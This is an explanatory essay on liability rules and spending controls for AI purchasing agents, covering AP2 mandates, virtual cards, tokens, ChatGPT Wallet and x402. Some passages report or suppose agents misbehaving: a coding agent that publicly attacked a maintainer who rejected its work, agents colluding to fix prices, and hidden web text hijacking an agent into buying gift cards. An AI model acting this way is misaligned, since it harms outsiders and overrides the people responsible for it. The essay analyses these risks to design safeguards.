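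In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *y* is the most the injurer can lose. If *h* is the harm from an accident, the level of care that is best for everyone together minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But when *y* is smaller than *h*, an injurer who is liable for every accident minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Here *y* is 10 and *h* is 100, so the operator ignores nine tenths of the harm.

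A small fund also encourages the operator to use the agent too much, as the cap did with the carton orders. The operator's expected cost is only 1 a year, so it will run the agent for a job worth 3 even though the agent causes an average of 10 in harm.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the operator owes damages however careful it was. The operator would install the limit only if the fund exceeded 40. Under a negligence rule, an operator that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Installing the limit would remove its whole expected payment instead of half, so a fund above 20 would be enough. Shavell likewise finds the problem less severe under negligence, but a fund of 10 is too small under either rule.

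Shavell's model concerns injurers who are short of money, but a liability cap would give the same weak incentives to avoid harm to a food company with $1 million in the bank. The company might still worry about its reputation or a regulator, which the model leaves out, but the cap would remove most of its financial reason to protect the florist.

### Larger funds, insurance and full liability

The table applies the main remedies to this example under strict liability. The last column gives the yearly gain above which the operator will run the agent. That threshold should be 7, the lowest total cost of running the agent, which is 2 for the limit plus 5 in expected harm.

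| Rule | Does the operator install the limit? | Strangers' expected uncompensated loss | Operator runs the agent for a gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at a fund of 10 | No | 9 | 1 |
| Liability capped at a required fund of 50 | Yes | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check for the limit | Yes | 0 | 7 |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | No | 0 | 10 |
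| Full liability for a principal that can pay 100 | Yes | 0 | 7 |

A large enough minimum fund works here, but it excludes people who could pay for the average harm and not the worst case. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out some people willing to pay that $100,000.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) shows that the best minimum in his model is always lower than the possible harm. If the possible harm is 100, someone with assets of 99 has almost the right incentives, so a requirement of 100 would exclude useful activity and prevent hardly any excess harm. He also finds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers consider the expected harm when they decide what to buy. That supports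 treating the printer differently from the florist, as long as the printer can find out how risky the agent is.

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh instead assume that care makes accidents less severe, and find that it could be best to ban people with too few assets from the activity altogether. Many software precautions work by reducing severity. A switch that stops an agent after a minute of failed requests doesn't prevent the first failure, but it might save the florist most of a day's sales.

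Insurance lets an operator cover a large possible loss without holding the whole sum. An operator with only 10 at stake would have little reason to buy it voluntarily, since nine tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. If the law requires full cover, an insurer that breaks even will charge 10 without the speed limit and 5 with it, so the operator will spend 2 on the speed limit to save 5 on the premium.

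If the insurer cannot tell whether an operator has installed the limit, it has to charge every operator the same premium. An operator with full cover then gains nothing by installing it. Injured strangers are still compensated, but accidents happen twice as often as they should. Shavell observes that insurers can check for a physical safety device more easily than they can judge behaviour. Similarly, an insurer could probably verify that an agent has a speed limit and keeps a log, but would find it harder to judge how carefully the staff write its instructions.

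Making the principal fully liable requires no fund or insurer, and it works well when the principal has enough property to pay for the harm. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that for other principals, personal bankruptcy still limits liability. Full liability can also encourage evasion. They cite tobacco and hazardous waste firms that moved their dangerous work into separate subsidiaries, and a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found small firms multiplied in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. An owner of AI agents could likewise limit liability by giving each agent its own LLC with $10,000, unless a court pierced the veil.

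Defenders of limited liability reply that few companies are known to have left their tort victims unpaid. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because lawyers seldom sue a defendant that has no money, so unpaid victims may never appear in court records.

Full liability is the better starting point for a food company with property of its own, since it gives the right incentives without anyone having to estimate the size of a fund. The case for compulsory insurance is stronger where a poorly funded operator could cause a large loss. Similarly, Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that compulsory insurance would work as a general solution, but would use it to discourage large firms from passing their oil tankers to owners with few assets.

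### What a stranger can claim in late 2026

A claimant in tort usually has to show that somebody was at fault. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article for actuaries, says that AI agents are tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners, which is roughly right for contracts but too simple for torts.

In an American negligence claim, the florist would have to prove that the food company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by running the agent without a speed limit. Even then, many courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses such as missed sales. The florist might do better with trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California relied on this claim to order a company to stop its automated searches of eBay's site.

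Vicarious liability would help the florist more, because it makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer was careful. It does not cover what lawyers call a frolic, when an employee pursues her own business. Yao would apply this distinction to AI agents. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had let it write a blog and had not read the post. The operator should be liable if the post was part of the agent's job, but the victim might have to pursue the developer instead if it was a frolic.

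Applying the doctrine this way would stretch it, because it ordinarily requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and the law does not treat software as capable of committing one. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Yao points out that the statute does not settle how a user and a developer should divide the loss.

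#### Europe's new product rules

In the European Union, a stranger may also have a claim against the maker of a defective agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and counts software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

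Only human beings can claim under the Directive, which covers three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. The results below assume that a defect in the agent caused the loss.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
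|---|---|
| Overloads the florist's website, which loses sales | No |
| Wipes a printer's customer database | No |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| Turns off a home's heating, so that the pipes burst | Yes |
| Spends a consumer's savings on the wrong thing | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for businesses that sell an agent under their own brand. They must pay for harm to people but not for lost money. Most of what a purchasing agent can do wrong involves money, so the Directive will matter less for it than for an agent that controls a boiler. A food company that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, so claims against the company still depend on national law.

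The change will not take effect in every country on time. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not submitted a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An EU directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so victims in Austria may have to wait for the national statute.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

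#### Insurers

Li thinks the unsettled question is how to price the risk. An agent can behave differently when given the same task twice, and often leaves too little evidence to show what it did and why. The insurer then cannot check whether care was taken, which is the problem in the fourth row of the table of remedies. Flaws shared by many agents make the risk even harder to price. Li describes a February 2026 attack that used malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to compromise more than 9,000 installations.

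A company's existing policies may cover some losses. Li expects cyber insurance to cover a leak of login details, and professional liability insurance to cover a settlement offer sent to the wrong person. But Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, so a principal cannot assume that its ordinary business policy covers its agent. In 2025 Armilla began selling a specialist policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to specify which losses the policy must cover.

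### Purchasing agents that agree on a price

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Suppose ten food companies each buy 100,000 cartons a year at $1 each, and their agents agree to pay no more than 80 cents. Each company saves $20,000 a year, and the suppliers lose a total of $200,000 a year.

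American antitrust law covers agreements among buyers as well as sellers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet growers sue over an agreement among sugar refiners on the price they would pay for beets. It is less clear whether a company has joined an agreement that its software made without instructions. If it has, the printers can claim three times their loss and collect the whole $600,000 from any one of the ten companies.

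| Rule | Most the ten companies pay together | What is left of their $200,000 saving |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender the agents | Almost nothing | Almost all of it |
| Liability capped at $10,000 each | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Repay what each company gained | $200,000 | Nothing |
| American antitrust damages | $600,000 | Nothing, and they lose another $400,000 |

Under the cap, every company makes a profit of $10,000 even if the printers discover the agreement and win. A manager who suspected what the agents were doing would have a reason not to ask. If the companies had to repay the gain, as Rome required of a master enriched by his slave's theft, they would lose the profit only when the printers found out. If the printers discovered one in three such agreements, triple damages would make the expected payment equal to the gain.

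The other remedies do little for the printers. The EU's product rules do not cover a business's lost income. An insurer may refuse to pay for price-fixing, and if it did pay, the companies would have less reason to prevent it. A speed limit and a good log are sensible, but neither would stop an agent from accepting another agent's bad proposal.

A printer that sold cartons at 80 cents did have a contract with the food company, and that contract might limit the printer's claims to the fund. The printer had accepted the risk that the company would not pay, but not the risk that ten buyers would fix the price. It was as unprotected against price fixing as the florist. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that it would not enforce an advance waiver of antitrust remedies.

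PYMNTS adds that the food company could also end up in a dispute with its AI supplier over who should have stopped the agents from agreeing. Even if it won, the cap in the supplier's terms might limit its award to $600.

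## Signed spending mandates

In most disputes about an agent's purchase, somebody will have to show what the user had allowed the agent to buy. Yao would have courts rely on the agent's log, but a shop cannot read that log before it makes a sale. A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The user makes it before the purchase, and the other party to the transaction can check it.

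Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for making and checking these records. Google proposed it with PayPal and other companies in September 2025. In 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, to develop into a standard. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on agents that pay bills in batches, used the AP2 text of 20 November 2026 for comparison. Version 0.2 was still current on that date.

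AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text, for example on a web page, takes control of an agent. AP2 therefore treats every AI model in a transaction as a possible attacker and leaves the checking to ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and puts the order together. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and collects her consent, and no AI model may run it. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds her payment details. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. One company may fill several or all of these roles. If the agent's maker also runs the wallet and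 the consent screen, it performs most of the checks on its own agent.

The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which account. This mandate goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

Each mandate has a closed form for one exact purchase. The merchant signs a checkout listing the goods and the price, and the closed checkout mandate contains this signed checkout. The closed payment mandate contains a hash of the same checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order. A user who is present approves both closed mandates herself.

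A user who will be away signs open mandates instead, which set limits that AP2 calls constraints. When the agent later finds a purchase that appears to fit these limits, it signs closed mandates for it. Whoever checks the purchase receives the open and closed mandates together.

An open mandate names the agent's public key. Spending under it requires a signature from the matching private key, so a stolen copy is useless on its own. The closed mandate contains a hash of the open one, so nobody can pair it with a more generous open mandate. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

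Either the user or the agent's provider can sign the open mandate. The user signs with her own key, which an outside issuer vouches for. The provider signs after showing her the terms, so if she later denies having agreed, its signature proves only that the provider recorded her consent.

The 2025 version had a cart mandate for users who were present, an intent mandate for users who were away, and a payment mandate to inform banks that an agent was involved. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025) explained all three for PayPal's developers. AP2's first roadmap left support for purchases in the user's absence to a later version. The intent mandate could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The current constraints are easier to enforce, because code can check whether a product number is on a list but cannot reliably determine whether a shoe is "good for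 long runs".

### What an open mandate can limit

| Constraint | Mandate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The seller is on the list |
| Line items | Checkout | The order has the required items in the required quantities, and nothing else |
| Amount range | Payment | The payment is within a minimum and maximum, in the right currency |
| Budget | Payment | This payment and all earlier ones stay within a total |
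| Recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has not used up its number of payments |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The recipient is on the list |
| Allowed instruments | Payment | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiators | Payment | The firm that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls within a set period |
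| Reference | Payment | The payment belongs to the matching open checkout mandate |

Developers can add constraints, but a checker that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, although few shops may be able to sell to a user's agent if she adds a new kind of limit.

An order must satisfy every line item in the mandate. If the mandate lists one pair of shoes and one pair of socks, an order for the shoes alone fails, so the agent cannot buy the shoes from one shop and the socks from another.

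The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, then gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, with no mention of cents. A developer who confused cents with dollars could turn a $120 limit into a $12,000 one.

### One pair of shoes before Friday

On Monday a runner asks her agent to buy one pair of a particular shoe for at most $120, from either of two shops, before Friday. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate specifies one pair, the two shops, and their product numbers for the shoe in her size. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 12,000 cents, lists the same shops as payees, allows only her usual card and requires payment by the end of Thursday. She reads the terms in her wallet app, approves them with a fingerprint and goes away for the week.

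On Wednesday the first shop offers the shoes for $112, including delivery, and signs a checkout. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate and sends the payment pair to the wallet. The wallet checks the pair and releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number and is tied to this purchase. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout pair. The shop checks the pair, and its processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout before charging the card.

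| Limit | Where the runner set it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The right shoe, one pair per order | Checkout mandate | The shop |
| One of the two shops | Both mandates | The shop and the wallet |
| At most $120 | Payment mandate | The wallet |
| Her usual card | Payment mandate | The wallet |
| Payment before Friday | Payment mandate | The wallet |
| No second pair from the other shop | A general rule of AP2 | The agent's signing code, and the wallet if its operator chooses |

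Now suppose the only offer is from the second shop, which charges $115 for the shoes and $10 for delivery. The order would pass the shop's own checks, because the shoe, quantity and seller match the checkout mandate, which contains no price limit. The agent's signing code should refuse to sign for $125. If it signs anyway, the wallet compares 12,500 cents with the limit of 12,000, returns an error and releases no token, so the shop cannot charge the card.

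The agent can keep looking until Thursday night, or the runner can come back and approve $125 herself. AP2 has an error code for bringing the user back when the checker cannot confirm that a purchase meets a constraint. Another code ends the attempt when a mandate does not authorise the purchase. The second code seems to fit an offer that is plainly $5 over her limit, but the definitions leave some room for a wallet to request her approval instead.

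The deadline applies only to the date of payment. None of the standard constraints covers delivery, so shoes that the agent pays for on Thursday may arrive the following week.

The one-pair limit is even weaker. If both shops offered the shoes at $112 and the agent ordered from each at the same moment, each shop would receive a valid order for one pair, and the runner could pay $224. AP2 forbids an agent from signing a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first, but this depends on the agent's signing code following the rule. AP2 allows wallets, networks and processors to refuse overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. A runner worried about paying twice would be safer with a wallet that refuses them.

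### What the receipts prove

After accepting or rejecting a mandate, the shop returns a signed checkout receipt, and its processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt records success or an error and contains a hash of the corresponding closed mandate. Anyone with the full set of mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and show that the shop accepted this order, at this price, under these limits. These records would disprove a later claim by the runner that she had allowed only $100, or by the shop that she had ordered two pairs.

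The receipts do not show that the shoes arrived or were a sensible choice. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others. It also has no automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate from the agent or the shop, so a bank handling a complaint may never see what the runner approved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to it.

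### Who keeps the running total

A budget is harder to check than a price limit, because the checker needs a record of every earlier payment. Suppose the food company gives its purchasing agent an open payment mandate with a budget of $10,000. If the agent pays a printer $6,000 and then tries to pay a label maker $5,000, the second payment should fail, because the total would be $11,000.

AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to track the total, but does not assign the job to one party. The label maker cannot do it because it does not check the payment mandate and does not know about the printer's sale. Its processor may not know about that sale either. The credential provider is the natural choice because the agent needs a token from it for each payment.

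This works if there is only one credential provider. If the mandate allowed two cards from different wallets, one wallet might have a record of only the $6,000 payment and the other of only the $5,000 payment, and both would go through. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a May 2026 proposal for an addition to AP2's sample code, describes a similar problem across merchants and demonstrates an outside budget authority that tracks total spending with all of them. The company would have to reveal to the authority what it spends with each supplier, and purchases would stop if the authority went offline. The food company could probably avoid the problem more simply by allowing only one card.

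Even a single provider has to record the first payment before it approves the next, or two simultaneous requests could both rely on the same $10,000. Katz's register has the same weakness. AP2 adds each amount to the total on approval, whereas *ActWithin* counts payments that have settled. If the printer cancelled the $6,000 order after approval, the agent might have only $4,000 left to spend, because AP2's budget rule has no step for restoring the money.

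Budgets are also hard to combine with other parts of the protocol. An agent needs the recurrence constraint to use one payment mandate repeatedly, but the general rule against presenting a mandate again has no stated exception for it. The line-item test also cannot spread one list of goods over several orders, so a company that wants its agent to buy packaging as needed may have to omit the list and rely on the approved suppliers and the budget instead.

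### Passing authority to another agent

The food company's agent might hand the tape order to a second agent that specialises in finding cheap tape. The second agent should not be able to do anything the first could not. Roman law was more generous to outsiders here, since Ulpian held a ship's operator liable for a deputy appointed by the captain, even if the operator had forbidden that appointment.

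AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents outside its current scope, but its general rules for checking mandates suggest how such delegation could work. A checker has to test the purchase against the constraints in every open mandate in the chain, so an agent can narrow the authority it passes on but cannot widen it. If the company's mandate allows payments of up to $500 and the first agent's mandate to the second allows $800, the second agent can still spend only $500 in one payment. In a longer chain, the last agent's limit per payment is the smallest limit in any of the mandates. If the mandates list approved suppliers, a supplier has to be on every list.

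Checking each link in a delegation chain separately does not protect a shared budget. An agent with $10,000 could give two sub-agents $7,000 each. Neither grant exceeds what the agent holds, but together they total $14,000. Somebody has to count both sub-agents' payments against the original $10,000 as well as against each sub-agent's own limit.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard, builds a similar chain from the credential provider to the user to the agent. The provider signs a credential that names the user's key and lasts about a year. With that key, the user signs limits that name the agent's key and last between a day and thirty days. The agent then signs the final purchase. That signature lasts about five minutes, so a thief who intercepted the final record would have little time to use it. The chain has no layer for a sub-agent. VI treats product name, brand,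 colour and size as information only, so it would enforce the runner's $120 limit but not her shoe size if the size appeared only in a description.

Google helped develop VI, and Mastercard has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance as well. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 and VI as complementary, since AP2 defines how users delegate authority and VI provides the evidence that they did.

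*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) considers what the chain of command among an organisation's agents should be, and proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, and would check an agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms as they happen. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes one created by another agent, so a sub-agent would presumably need a responsible person or company behind it too. AULA also includes a "legal kill switch" for revoking an agent's authority. If somebody took over the food company's purchasing agent, the company would want the revocation to stop every sub-agent as well, so that it didn't have to find each one and cancel its authority separately.

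Revocation helps only if suppliers check for it before they sell. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave testing the framework in practice as an open question.

### A mandate and a Roman appointment

The closest Roman counterpart to a mandate is the praepositio, the appointment of a manager. A mandate likewise shows outsiders what the agent may do. It is more reliable than a notice on a shop front, which rain could wash away, and the merchant has to check it before completing the order. It is also less flexible, because a Roman manager appointed to buy stock could usually borrow the money for it, whereas an AP2 agent has only the authority its mandates give it.

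Under AP2, though, the merchant and the payment side see different limits. This helps the runner, since a shop that knew she would pay $120 would have little reason to offer $112, but it could hurt the food company. Suppose the company's checkout mandate lets its agent order cartons from the printer, and its payment mandate caps each payment at $10,000. The printer can see that the agent is allowed to order cartons but might never see the $10,000 cap, which would then protect the company no better than any other private limit. The company could define a new constraint that puts a maximum price in the checkout mandate, but printers would have to refuse the agent's orders until their software recognised it.

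Signing a mandate also doesn't set any money aside. The runner could sign ten $120 mandates against a card with $200 of credit left, and the shop would learn whether it will be paid only when its processor charges the card. If she becomes insolvent, the mandate doesn't give the shop first claim on her assets.

A mandate does not cap liability. Mehrotra wrote that AP2 ties accountability to the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent, but this does not settle which of the three bears a particular loss. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can prove an agent had technical authorisation but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. If the agent orders the $60,000 of cartons on credit, the wallet will block the payment, but the company will probably still owe the money.

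## Prepaid accounts, card tokens and wallets

A mandate records what an agent may spend but doesn't provide the money. The principal can either set aside a separate sum for the agent or give it restricted access to a larger account. If the food company puts $500 in a separate account, a hijacked agent can lose at most $500. If the agent instead has a card number that draws on a $50,000 credit line, the company depends on somebody to refuse the wrong payments.

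### Ten payments of $90

Suppose the company limits its agent to $100 per payment. Text hidden on a web page then tricks the agent into buying ten gift cards at $90 each. Every payment is under the limit, so all ten go through and the company spends $900.

A cumulative limit of $300 would have blocked seven of the ten payments. The first three come to $270, and the fourth would have brought the total to $360. The agent could still have spent the remaining $30 on something cheaper.

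| Protection besides the $100 limit | Payments that go through | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $900 |
| A separate account holding $500 | 5 | $450 |
| A cumulative limit of $300 | 3 | $270 |
| The same $300 limit, but the count returns to zero after the fifth attempt | 6 | $540 |

The count in the last row might reset to zero because a new week has begun, or because the software has lost its record of earlier payments. Some current designs allow one or the other.

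### Prepaid accounts and virtual cards

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, launched PayBox, a prepaid wallet for AI agents, in July 2026. The user loads it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency and connects it to Claude or ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) described the agent as "effectively carrying a purse of money".

The provider of a prepaid account can enforce the limit by comparing each payment with the balance. The limit therefore applies to total spending, though one bad purchase could use all of it. The owner can stop the agent by disconnecting it or withdrawing the money. Someone who steals the agent's access can spend what is left but cannot reach the owner's bank account, unless the owner has turned on automatic top-ups, which give the wallet restricted access to that account.

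A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for limited use. It often draws on an existing credit line, so it isn't necessarily prepaid. The issuer checks the limits whenever a merchant requests payment, and can cancel the number without replacing the main card. A thief who copies the number can use it only within those limits. But a "$100 virtual card" might allow $100 in total or $100 per payment. In the gift card example, the difference is $810, because a $100 total would cover only one card.

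In October 2026 the payment processor FIS called for virtual cards specifically for agents, with spending limits, approved merchants and automatic expiry, according to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026).

### Tokens for one seller or one agent

Stripe, a payments company, offers a narrower credential called a shared payment token. It was part of Stripe's work with OpenAI on Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. The shopping platform stores the buyer's card in its own Stripe account, then issues a token that only one seller can charge. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the platform sets the token's maximum to the transaction total. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets a seller charge up to $10 within 24 hours.

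Stripe records how much the seller has charged to a token and deactivates the token when the total reaches the maximum. But that total doesn't include what the buyer has spent with other sellers. If the hijacked agent bought its gift cards from ten different shops, the platform could issue ten valid $90 tokens. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep a total across all the tokens.

The platform can revoke a token at any time. A stolen token is little use to anyone but the seller it names, and the seller never receives the card number. The platform's Stripe credentials are much more valuable to a thief, who could presumably use them to issue new tokens against the stored cards.

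Meow's *Create Payment Token* describes a similar service for business cards. The business's software requests a Stripe token by sending an amount, a merchant's name and a description of the task. Anyone who steals the software's access key can choose the amount, so the business also needs a limit on the card itself.

Card networks can also tie a token to the agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes Visa credentials "bound to a specific agent", so a copied token should be useless to another agent. Mastercard was already introducing a competing service, Agent Pay, globally in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. With both networks, the money stays in the cardholder's account or credit line, and the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

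### From the Visa agreement to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the service was prone to errors and that merchants disliked its 4 per cent fee. On 10 June, Visa (2026) announced an agreement to bring its payment network into OpenAI's products. Users would control their agents through spending limits, permitted merchant types and required approvals. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* adds that OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy computing power within such limits. The companies did not yet have a launch date.

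OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, published on 13 November 2026, announced the product that followed, a wallet built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. It relies on approvals alone, with a security check required for every purchase. The wallet is initially available to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro through OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots.

The user registers a card once. Her dot then fills a basket on the merchant's ordinary website and sends her an approval screen showing the merchant, the items, the total and the card. She approves with her face or a fingerprint. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to her real card (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

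PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), from a Korean developer forum, summarises the wallet's terms and help pages. In OpenAI's demonstration video, a user asks for a gift costing about $100, and the dot finds a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax. The user approves a total of $66.30, which is the limit that counts, as the $100 was only an instruction to the dot. Under the terms, her approval covers only the purchase shown on the screen, and the dot must ask again if anything important changes before payment.

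If the network also ties the substitute number to that merchant and amount, a thief who copied the number could do little with it. If only OpenAI's terms impose the restriction, the user would depend on her bank's ordinary fraud checks. A thief who took over the dot itself would still need her approval for each new purchase.

PyTorchKR reports that the wallet accepts American credit cards but not debit or virtual cards. A user who wanted to limit her dot's spending to $300 therefore could not do it by registering a virtual card with that amount on it. Preset spending limits are planned but not yet available.

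ChatGPT Wallet would ask the user to approve each of the ten gift cards separately, which is good protection if the user reads the requests. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product officer, imagines a customer who has approved a thousand purchases and whose agent then asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that approval for every purchase should disappear, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. If OpenAI drops the requirement, users will need a cumulative limit much more than they do now.

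### Shops and banks that refuse outside agents

Shops and banks can impose their own limits, whatever the user has allowed. Some retailers were banning AI agents from their sites when ChatGPT Wallet launched, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Other shops may block agents by accident. Pogorelec points out that retailers that have spent years tuning their defences against automated checkout now have to distinguish the bots they want from the ones they don't. In its guidance, OpenAI asks merchants to recognise signed requests from its agents.

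Walmart took a more permissive approach. In October 2026 it announced Agent Profiles, planned for November, which would let customers set spending limits or require approval before an agent completes a purchase. Cross also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money but let them read account information. Schwab says it stops a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week.

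The banks' caution makes sense. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has almost unrestricted access to her account, since the bank cannot easily tell which transfers she would have wanted. A small prepaid account would limit the damage from unwanted transfers even if the bank couldn't identify them.

### Paying through x402

x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a web service without a card or an account with the seller. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a rarely used web status code. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, developed it with partners and has processed more than 100 million x402 payments on two blockchains, which are shared public ledgers (Coinbase gives no date for the figure).

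Suppose the food company's agent requests a report on carton prices. The seller's server replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator checks the payment, and the server prepares the report. The facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the report. Agents usually pay in USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar.

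Under the standard's "exact" scheme, the usual signature for USDC authorises one transfer. It fixes the payer, the payee, the amount and when the payment is valid, and a unique number prevents anyone from using it twice. An example in the specification, *Scheme*, pays one cent and expires after 65 seconds. Changing the amount or the payee would invalidate the signature, so a facilitator cannot alter either, and a thief who intercepts a signed payment gains nothing.

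Stealing the wallet's signing key is far worse, because the thief could sign new payments until the balance ran out. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, completed payments under the exact scheme are irreversible, so the owner gets money back only if the recipient returns it, whereas a cardholder could dispute the charge.

Coinbase's *x402 in the CDP SDK*, the manual for its developer toolkit, describes spending limits that can be set below the wallet's balance. A developer can set a maximum per payment, a maximum total over a period such as 24 hours, and a list of approved payees. The program that makes the agent's payments enforces these limits. By default it keeps the running total in temporary memory, which a restart erases, so restarting the program after the fifth gift card would produce the $540 loss in the earlier table. Two copies of the agent would also keep separate totals. Developers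 can fix both problems by storing the total in a shared database.

A database does not protect the company from someone with the agent's credentials, though. The toolkit includes a function that signs payments directly, without going through the program that checks the limits. Unless Coinbase's servers apply another rule, the balance is the only limit a thief cannot avoid. The owner can respond by moving the remaining money to another wallet before the thief takes it. It is safest to keep very little in the wallet, which is practical when a request costs a cent but much less so when the agent buys cartons.

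### Wallets that enforce their own rules

A smart-contract wallet is a blockchain account controlled by a program. The owner can give the agent a temporary key and have the program restrict what the agent can do with it. The program runs on the blockchain, so an attacker who takes over the agent's computer can't switch off the restrictions.

Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes one such system. The owner signs a permission naming a spender, a currency and an allowance for each period, such as $300 a week. The documentation for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, also lists start and end dates. The program records what the spender has used in the current period and rejects any payment that would push the total above the allowance. With that $300 allowance, it would allow three of the ten $90 payments.

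These permissions have no separate limit per payment, so the agent could spend the full $300 at once. The basic fields also don't restrict whom it ultimately pays. Because the allowance resets at fixed times, a thief could take $300 just before the week ended and another $300 a minute later. The 24-hour limit in Coinbase's toolkit avoids this by checking spending over the previous 24 hours each time the agent makes a payment, but it is easier to bypass.

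The owner can revoke a permission by sending an instruction to the blockchain. Until the blockchain processes that instruction, a thief with the spender's key can keep using the allowance. If the owner doesn't notice the theft, the thief gets a new allowance every week until the permission expires.

The agent's money remains in the owner's main wallet. Coinbase's engineers made the permission program an additional owner of that wallet, so the program can move the owner's funds, within limits set by its code. A serious bug in that code could therefore expose far more than $300. The owner could reduce this risk by putting $300 in a separate wallet and granting the permission there.

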